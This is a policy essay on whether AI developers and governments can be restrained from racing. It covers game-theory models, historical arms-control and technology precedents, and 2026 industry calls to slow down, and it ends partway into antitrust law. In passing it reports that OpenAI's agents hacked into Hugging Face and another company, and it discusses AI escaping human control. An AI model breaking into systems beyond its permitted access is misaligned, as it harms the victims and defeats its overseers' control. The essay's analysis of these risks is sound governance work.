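Their main disagreement is about whether AI can improve itself enormously without more chips or more real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, which is much sooner than he used to expect, as far as the forecasts can be compared.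 In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers an earlier discussion, he argued that AI would need 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy.

The two men also disagree about how AIs would treat people once AIs were far more numerous and intelligent than humans, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. This may matter more than the dates, since a fast transition to AIs that care about people would be far less dangerous than a slow one to AIs that don't.

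Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One worry raised in the discussion was that "people still won't understand what's at stake." But even his lower estimate is roughly a one-in-six chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, which is far too likely for a government to rely on slow adoption and make no other plans. Erdil and Kokotajlo both want a plan for one, and they agree that if dealing with it might require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

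## Does self-interest force rivals to keep racing?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, but he left open what America would do if China did. If America would pause too, the two countries mainly need reasons to trust each other. If each would instead use the other's pause to pull ahead, trust wouldn't be enough.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that rivals might face. In a trust dilemma, each side would hold back if it expected the other to, but races if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Diplomacy can resolve a trust dilemma by giving each government good reason to believe the other will hold back. In a prisoner's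 dilemma, a government that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own, so a treaty would also need penalties large enough to remove that gain.

People often confuse prisoner's dilemmas with trust dilemmas. Axios called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because they might all be safer if they slowed down together, while any company that slowed alone would risk defeat, but that description fits a trust dilemma just as well.

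### How one game turns into the other

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American policy research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either careful development or accelerated development that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the catastrophic risks.

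Suppose *A* is 12, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Two careful countries can each expect 7, the average of 12 and 2. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, minus *c*. If *c* is 2, the payoffs are as follows, with America's first in each pair.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| America accelerates | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

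This is a prisoner's dilemma. America gets 8 instead of 7 by accelerating if China is careful, and 5 instead of 2 if China accelerates. China reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 5, when both would have gotten 7 by being careful. In the next case, *c* is 4 and everything else is the same.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| America accelerates | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

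This is a trust dilemma, in which America does best by matching China. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are now both stable, meaning that neither country could gain by changing course alone. The switch happens where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from jumping ahead of a careful rival. In this example, that gain is 3.

Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. But the RAND model suggests that fear of disaster alone won't stop a race already under way. Once China accelerates, America faces the same harm from disaster, *c*, whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. Neither country would hold back alone, however large *c* became.

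In a second version of the model, countries choose again in each round until one reaches AGI, while earning returns from ordinary AI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain cooperation even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries expect AGI to be distant and careful development yields higher returns in the meantime than a mutual rush. If they expect AGI next year, the threat is weak because little time remains to punish cheating. Short timelines therefore make an agreement harder to keep as well as more urgent. Root (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

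### Rivals, hostility and knowing too much

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which developers choose how many precautions to take. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causes a disaster.

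A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *h* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *h* measures hostility. When *h* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *h* is 1, it sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*hn*), or zero if *μ* is at least *hn*. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, which means a team can overcome even the largest gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

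| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *h* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes disaster less likely here, and more teams generally make it more likely. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

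Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong's model is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners. This result may not count against proposals such as Jakub Pachocki's, under which developers would publish how capable their models are, because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions before the race and can't respond to a rival's moves. In a real race, a developer that saw a rival speed up could do the same, and the prospect of that response might deter the rival from speeding up in the first place.

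### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can check the calculation. A leading country and a following one each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities determine what is rational:

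- *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If *C* is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 it gets nothing.
- *Δ* is the capability gap between the leader and the follower.
- *σ* is uncertainty. The higher it is, the more often the follower wins anyway.
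- *s* is the safety level, which is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing country that wins therefore has a 15% chance of losing control.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5%.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)). Racing against a country that has paused is worth an extra 1 − *s* of capability, and dividing this by *σ* gives the boost, *B*. Let *L* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will stick to a mutual pause if

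*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *L* − 1

and it will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *L* − 1.

If two countries are equal, *L* is 0.5. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, *B* is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. A mutual pause is then stable once *C* reaches 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. Pausing alone is rational only once *C* reaches 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. The next table shows what one of the countries can expect at three values of *C*.

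| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Match the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at *C* = 3 it is a trust dilemma. At *C* = 10 neither country needs an agreement, because each does better to pause even if its rival races, though only slightly. Pausing alone is justified only at such a high *C* because it cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but reduces the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%. The risk stays high because the rival will probably win and may lose control.

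The same formulas show how much trust a trust dilemma requires. At *C* = 2, a country should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. At *C* = 3 it needs to be 48% sure, and at *C* = 6 only 13%. Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for evidence that the rival will pause, and vice versa.

If *W* drops to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. At *C* = 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The rational choices at *C* = 3 and *C* = 10 stay the same, although at 3 each country now needs less trust. Governments can therefore change the game without persuading anyone that AI is more dangerous. A credible promise to share the benefits, or not to use superintelligence to subjugate the loser, would make it safer for a rival to hold back, while talk of an "eternal 1991" makes it riskier.

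A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose *W* is 1 again, *C* is 3 and *Δ* is 0.2, which would give the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. The leader should pause whatever the follower does, because its threshold for pausing alone is a *C* of only about 1.35. The follower won't join even a mutual pause until *C* reaches about 3.56, so it races, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. This partly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for staying ahead. A lead gives a country room to be careful, but it also leaves its rival with less to lose by taking risks. America's real lead can't be compared with this one because *Δ* has no real-world unit.

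### What the model leaves out

If both countries pause under this model's "moratorium," one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, with no risk of losing control. The moratorium is therefore closer to slow, careful development on both sides than to a halt or to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. It also assumes that enough care would make superintelligence perfectly safe.

A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers an agreement under which nobody builds at all. A country that broke it would build alone and end up with either victory or doom. If doom is *d* times as bad as victory is good, compared with a world where nobody builds, breaking the agreement is a losing bet whenever the risk of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). That threshold is 10% if *d* is 9 and 1% if *d* is 99. Breaking the agreement would be a losing bet at the 15% risk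 that Roussel and colleagues assume if *d* were above about 5.7. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how sure each side needs to be that the other will comply. So a real halt could also be stable if the risk of doom is above the threshold and each side is sure enough that the other will comply.

The results also depend on fixing the risk at 15%, because *s* determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a country gains from it. With equal countries and *W* at 1, a 5% risk makes a mutual pause stable once *C* reaches about 2.9. A 30% risk lowers this to about 0.6, but also raises the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 21, because a rival that takes more risk also moves faster. In reality, a country might gain speed with little added risk, or take more risk and gain little speed.

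The model also allows each country only one move, so neither can respond to the other. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a pause is rational. In their formulas, *σ* measures how much luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the countries always wins. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, so rivals have more reason to hold back when sacrificing safety is less likely to bring victory.

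None of this overturns the main result, that enough fear of losing control can make restraint in a rival's own interest. But it does mean nobody should treat 1.59 as a real-world estimate.

### When the players are companies

A company's self-interest is narrower than a country's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about their own profits, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end those profits. Each can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable company is ahead of it.

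Suppose that progress at full speed raises a company's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half that speed. If the danger is constant, the companies can't keep a shared pace when the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, which makes it a trust dilemma. Above 10%, pacing is stable but constant racing isn't. Companies whose profits would grow faster would tolerate more risk.

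This is encouraging, since it shows that companies with no concern for the public might slow down even without a law. But they would slow down only when the risks reached a level the public might find outrageous, and they would ignore any disaster that left their own business intact.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone notices, it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, so embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but they studied information about how close a rival was. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, companies benefit from learning whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace. Publishing pretraining loss would reveal both how close a rival is and whether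 it is keeping to that pace.

Some leaders of these companies describe a trust dilemma. At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is still hard. In its model, a company that stops can't restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If each company has too little trust that the other is rational enough ever to stop, both race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because it tempts each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

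The race also involves more than two companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a critical number of competitors, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar condition the "suicide region" and attributes it to the winner getting almost the entire prize. It proposes that companies commit in advance to sharing any windfall, which amounts to lowering *W*.

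### When leaders disagree about the danger

So far both sides have agreed on how bad losing control would be. Suppose two equal countries disagree, with *W* at 1. If America puts *C* at 3 and China puts it at 1, China will race whatever America does, so America will race too, even though it would have kept an agreement. If America puts *C* at 10 instead, it will pause alone and probably lose. A mutual pause requires both governments to be above the threshold and each to believe that the other is. A government that fears losing control therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

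Roussel and colleagues think leaders' estimates of *C* are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. The record since then is more mixed. *Qiushi* has warned that AI might threaten human survival, while Donald Trump has compared such warnings to hoaxes.

A higher *C* might not change anyone's behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 people play a simple race in pairs for money. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe ones. Unsafe steps raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose the unsafe step at least as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had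 just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test the effect of the opponent's last move. A setback in their game also hurt only the player who took the risk, so it wasn't much like losing control of AI, and governments have longer to think than the players did. But if leaders behave at all like these players, a rival's visible restraint may do more to slow the race than another report on its dangers.

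### Signs of which game is being played

Rivals' reactions to a slowdown are the most direct evidence of whether self-interest forces them to keep racing. If OpenAI and Google adopt delays like Anthropic's, they probably see a trust dilemma. If they speed up to exploit the gap, they may see a prisoner's dilemma, or they may doubt that Anthropic has slowed. Their reactions are therefore informative only if they can confirm the slowdown.

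A government's attitude to inspection is also evidence of what it wants. A government that wants mutual restraint has a reason to let inspectors into its own data centres, because it needs its rival to believe that it is holding back. A government that hopes to cheat would want to inspect its rival's data centres while keeping its own closed.

The case for racing also depends on how quickly followers catch up. If they keep matching the leader within months, winning is worth less and the case weakens. If recursive self-improvement makes leads grow, *W* will rise towards 1, and rivals who could have trusted each other in 2026 may later face a prisoner's dilemma.

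The easiest test is to ask leaders what they would do if inspectors confirmed that everyone else had stopped. Hassabis and Amodei have answered a similar question. Bessent's remark applies only if China refuses.

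## Has competition over a dangerous technology been restrained before?

In game theory, rivals hold back when they fear disaster enough or trust each other enough. Real societies have sometimes forgone powerful technologies, contrary to the claim that they never do. Sweden dropped its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, Germany shut down working reactors, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby. The record is mixed, though, when the technology would put a society ahead of its rivals.

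The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller never built the bomb he wanted, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that states never built.

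But anyone who looks for cases of restraint will find some, so the list can't show how likely restraint is without a matching count of the technologies that states considered and then built. Some of the cases also have little to do with danger. Maas says early electric cars lost out because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered too.

The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023 the project had investigated only three cases, and the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed eleven more as merely plausible.

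The cases in the next table are famous ones, so they aren't a fair sample either, but they include failures as well as successes.

| Case | What it limited | What a defector could gain | How others could check | Trigger | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | A monopoly on the bomb | UN ownership and inspection | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Never took effect |
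| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Somewhat better weapons | Each side's own sensors | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | Still in force |
| Strategic arms limits (SALT I), 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | More missiles, or a shield | Satellites | Near-equal arsenals, high costs | Launchers: five years, then informally; defences: until 2002 |
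| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing and stockpiling germ weapons | A secret weapon | No inspections | America gave up its own in 1969 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Asilomar, 1975 | The riskiest genetic experiments | Scientific priority | Colleagues, then funders | Scientists' own warnings | Strict rules lasted a few years |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Cloned babies | Fame, some fertility business | National laws, publicity | Dolly the sheep | Nearly 30 years so far |
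| Genetically modified crops in Europe, from the late 1990s | New approvals and planting | Cheaper harvests | Licences, crop tests | Food scares and protests | Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers still plant little |
| German nuclear power, from 2002 | All reactors | Low-carbon power, company profits | Licences, visible plants | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Last reactors closed in 2023 |

### Weapons that rivals agreed to limit

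In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. An expert group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a UN agency that would own all uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the UN, made it much less attractive to Moscow. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. The Soviet Union would also have had to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything important. Moscow was also unwilling to take the first risk, and demanded instead that the United States destroy its bombs within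 three months and that each country punish its own violators.

By the end of the year the talks had failed, and the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, among other things, were more than enough to explain the failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a finding that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That reason matters especially for AI, because China could say the same of any AI treaty that the United States drafted while ahead. Still, ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

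The Partial Test Ban required much less. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but the two countries went on to explode more than a thousand bombs underground. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the open air for years.

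The Biological Weapons Convention went further on paper, banning the weapons completely, but it had no inspectors. The United States had already decided that it didn't need germ weapons, since it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The convention may have discouraged other countries, but the Soviet case shows that a great power can cheat on a large scale for well over a decade if nobody can inspect its laboratories.

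### Would a country slightly behind accept a freeze?

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post, suggests that AI companies lengthen the time between their releases by two weeks each time, until it reaches perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Chinese companies might agree because a few weeks' delay matters little to a company already months behind, and a slower leader is easier to catch. The post compares them to the Soviet Union at the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It says the Soviets were slightly behind and preferred freezing a small American lead to risking defeat in an unlimited race.

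The history mostly contradicts this. According to *SALT Treaties*, the United States proposed arms talks in December 1966, but the Soviet Union put off a decision until May 1968, when it could expect to have as many weapons as the United States before long. *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* concludes that President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, were too optimistic in hoping that the cost of an arms race would persuade Moscow to accept American superiority.

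By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, the Soviets had more land-based missiles. Their total rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks while America's stayed at 1,054, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States still led in warheads and long-range bombers, so neither side had to accept second place.

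The agreement also left a large gap because it limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. *Diverting the Arms Race* describes how Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger bet that missiles with several warheads would restore American superiority. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973, and both arsenals kept growing. A treaty that limited chips could likewise push competition into better algorithms.

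In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States. If SALT is a guide, Beijing is unlikely to accept a freeze that preserves this gap. It would have more reason to accept a ceiling that let it catch up, as in Plan A, but Washington would then have to give up its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower is also harder to persuade than the leader.

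Longer gaps between releases would be easier for both sides to accept, partly because they restrict so little. Companies could still use unreleased models to build better ones.

### Laboratories and markets

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the halt with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier work. Scher and colleagues point out that the rules still prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

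Asilomar is the best precedent for people who want to slow AI without stopping it. Researchers paused some genetic engineering experiments, resumed them with safeguards, and loosened the safeguards when the evidence allowed. But the pause lasted only a few months, and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object, whereas an AI company would have to hold back its main product.

Human cloning had even less to offer. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, so trying it with people would have been reckless. Dozens of countries banned it, although the UN managed only a non-binding declaration and the United States never passed a federal ban. Barnett and colleagues reasonably dismiss cloning as a weak counterexample to their theory. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related taboo against editing the genes of future children. A Chinese court jailed him for three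 years, but only after gene-edited children had been born.

Genetically modified crops and nuclear power are tougher tests of restraint, because companies had already built businesses on them. European governments stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease and other food scares had damaged trust in regulators. None of those scares involved a modified crop. Europe later planted about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops a year, against more than 70 million in the United States, but it kept importing them.

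Germany decided to phase out its reactors, extended their lives in 2010, and reversed the extension after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The extension would have earned energy companies around €73 billion in extra profits, according to Charlie Harrison in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of the German exit by 10–30 percentage points and of the European halt on crop approvals by 30–50. These are rough judgements based on a few hours' research into each case, but they suggest that the public can defeat a profitable industry, at least in one region. Neither decision stopped other countries from using the technology.

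According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, much of the power to restrain a technology comes from social norms backed by law. A company that built an illegal reactor would face disgrace as well as a fine. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Once countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive.

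Norms can also collapse quickly. Scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet artificially, until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold.

### What carries over to AI

Restraint has lasted longest where violations were easy to see and countries lost little by complying. A nuclear explosion, a missile silo and a working reactor are hard to hide. Countries that gave up atmospheric tests could test underground, and those that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas. A shocking event often preceded restraint, though at Asilomar a warning from respected scientists was enough.

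Some of this holds for AI. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford, and people who gave up superintelligence could keep using less capable models. Superintelligence also doesn't exist yet, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that stopping an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning about AI, but it was far less severe than Hiroshima, and Congress hasn't passed a law in response.

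The potential profit from AI is a bigger obstacle to restraint than profit was in any of these cases. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet could be worth $1–10 trillion a year, but nobody could have collected most of that money. This is its main reason for doubting its own examples. AI companies can charge for what they build, and military demand for AI may never level off. Extra warheads added little once each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, which made SALT easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

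Software makes violations harder to see. A data centre training a dangerous model may look from outside like one updating a search engine. The superpowers had a similar problem when they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and inspections close enough to tell the difference would have exposed other military secrets. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by limiting all large training runs, but it would also restrict valuable civilian work.

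*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests controls like those on nuclear technology for dangerous AI that needs substantial resources and physical assets that governments can monitor. For dangerous AI that is widely accessible, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model. If better algorithms eventually make even large data centres unnecessary, the nuclear approach could work for a while and then fail.

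Partial success may also be worth much less with superintelligence than it was with nuclear testing. The ban on atmospheric tests spared the world most of the fallout even though France and China kept conducting them. But if one superintelligence could escape human control, a treaty that stopped every developer but one might fail completely.

Finally, nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. The test ban's negotiators could define a nuclear explosion, but proposed limits on training AI differ by a factor of a thousand. It is just as unclear when a limit should end. Finke examined major arms and environmental agreements and found none that specified what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty lapsed. Their provisions for ending mostly covered the withdrawal of a single country.

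Finke proposes starting with a fixed-length pause, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Such an easy exit might persuade more governments to sign, but it would leave the others little time to respond if the United States or China withdrew.

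## Can companies slow down together without a law?

A treaty could take years to negotiate, but in 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted a slower pace immediately. Although no law required one, individual companies held back some of their models and gave outside assessors access. But they did not announce a common limit on their pace, and American law may forbid one.

### The calls to slow down

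In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

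The statement warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks this helped it attract so many signatures, since people who consider a slowdown premature can still want the option. Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, finds the wording too soft. He says that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, it would close immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's effect on commuting.

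The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) gives a total of nearly 1,400 by mid-September, so about four-fifths of those signatories had joined on the first day. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

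These are small minorities, but they include some of the most senior people in the industry, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was partly a company position as well as an appeal from worried staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. The statement also won some support in Congress. Gottheimer backed it in August and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

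On 12 September Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down now. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

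*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how other technology leaders disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could do so without coordinating with anyone. Meta's chief scientist, however, had signed a statement that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

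With these companies refusing, a slowdown may achieve little. Leicht warns that the world would face almost as much risk if even one major company defected. The companies that did agree also had different arrangements in mind. Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, while Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release. Leicht said in mid-September that the rest of the industry had barely engaged with the substance of Amodei's plan.

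### How the two governments responded

President Trump rejected the calls within days. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why executives would want rules that could bankrupt them. A week after Amodei's essay, he said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but he gave few details.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this partly reflected fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He also thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Two months later, *Qiushi* published a warning that gives his prediction some support, though the journal didn't endorse a slowdown.

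On 29 September the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI mandatory, so companies that wanted a common pace still had no federal law to hold their rivals to it.

US-China diplomacy moved a little further. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. In November Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The phrase could cover anything from an emergency telephone line to a limit on training, and it commits neither country to slowing down. Still, even a modest agreement would weaken the excuse that China makes a slowdown impossible.

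### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, without considering the reasons. One is an agreement to limit output, because companies that jointly produce less can usually charge more.

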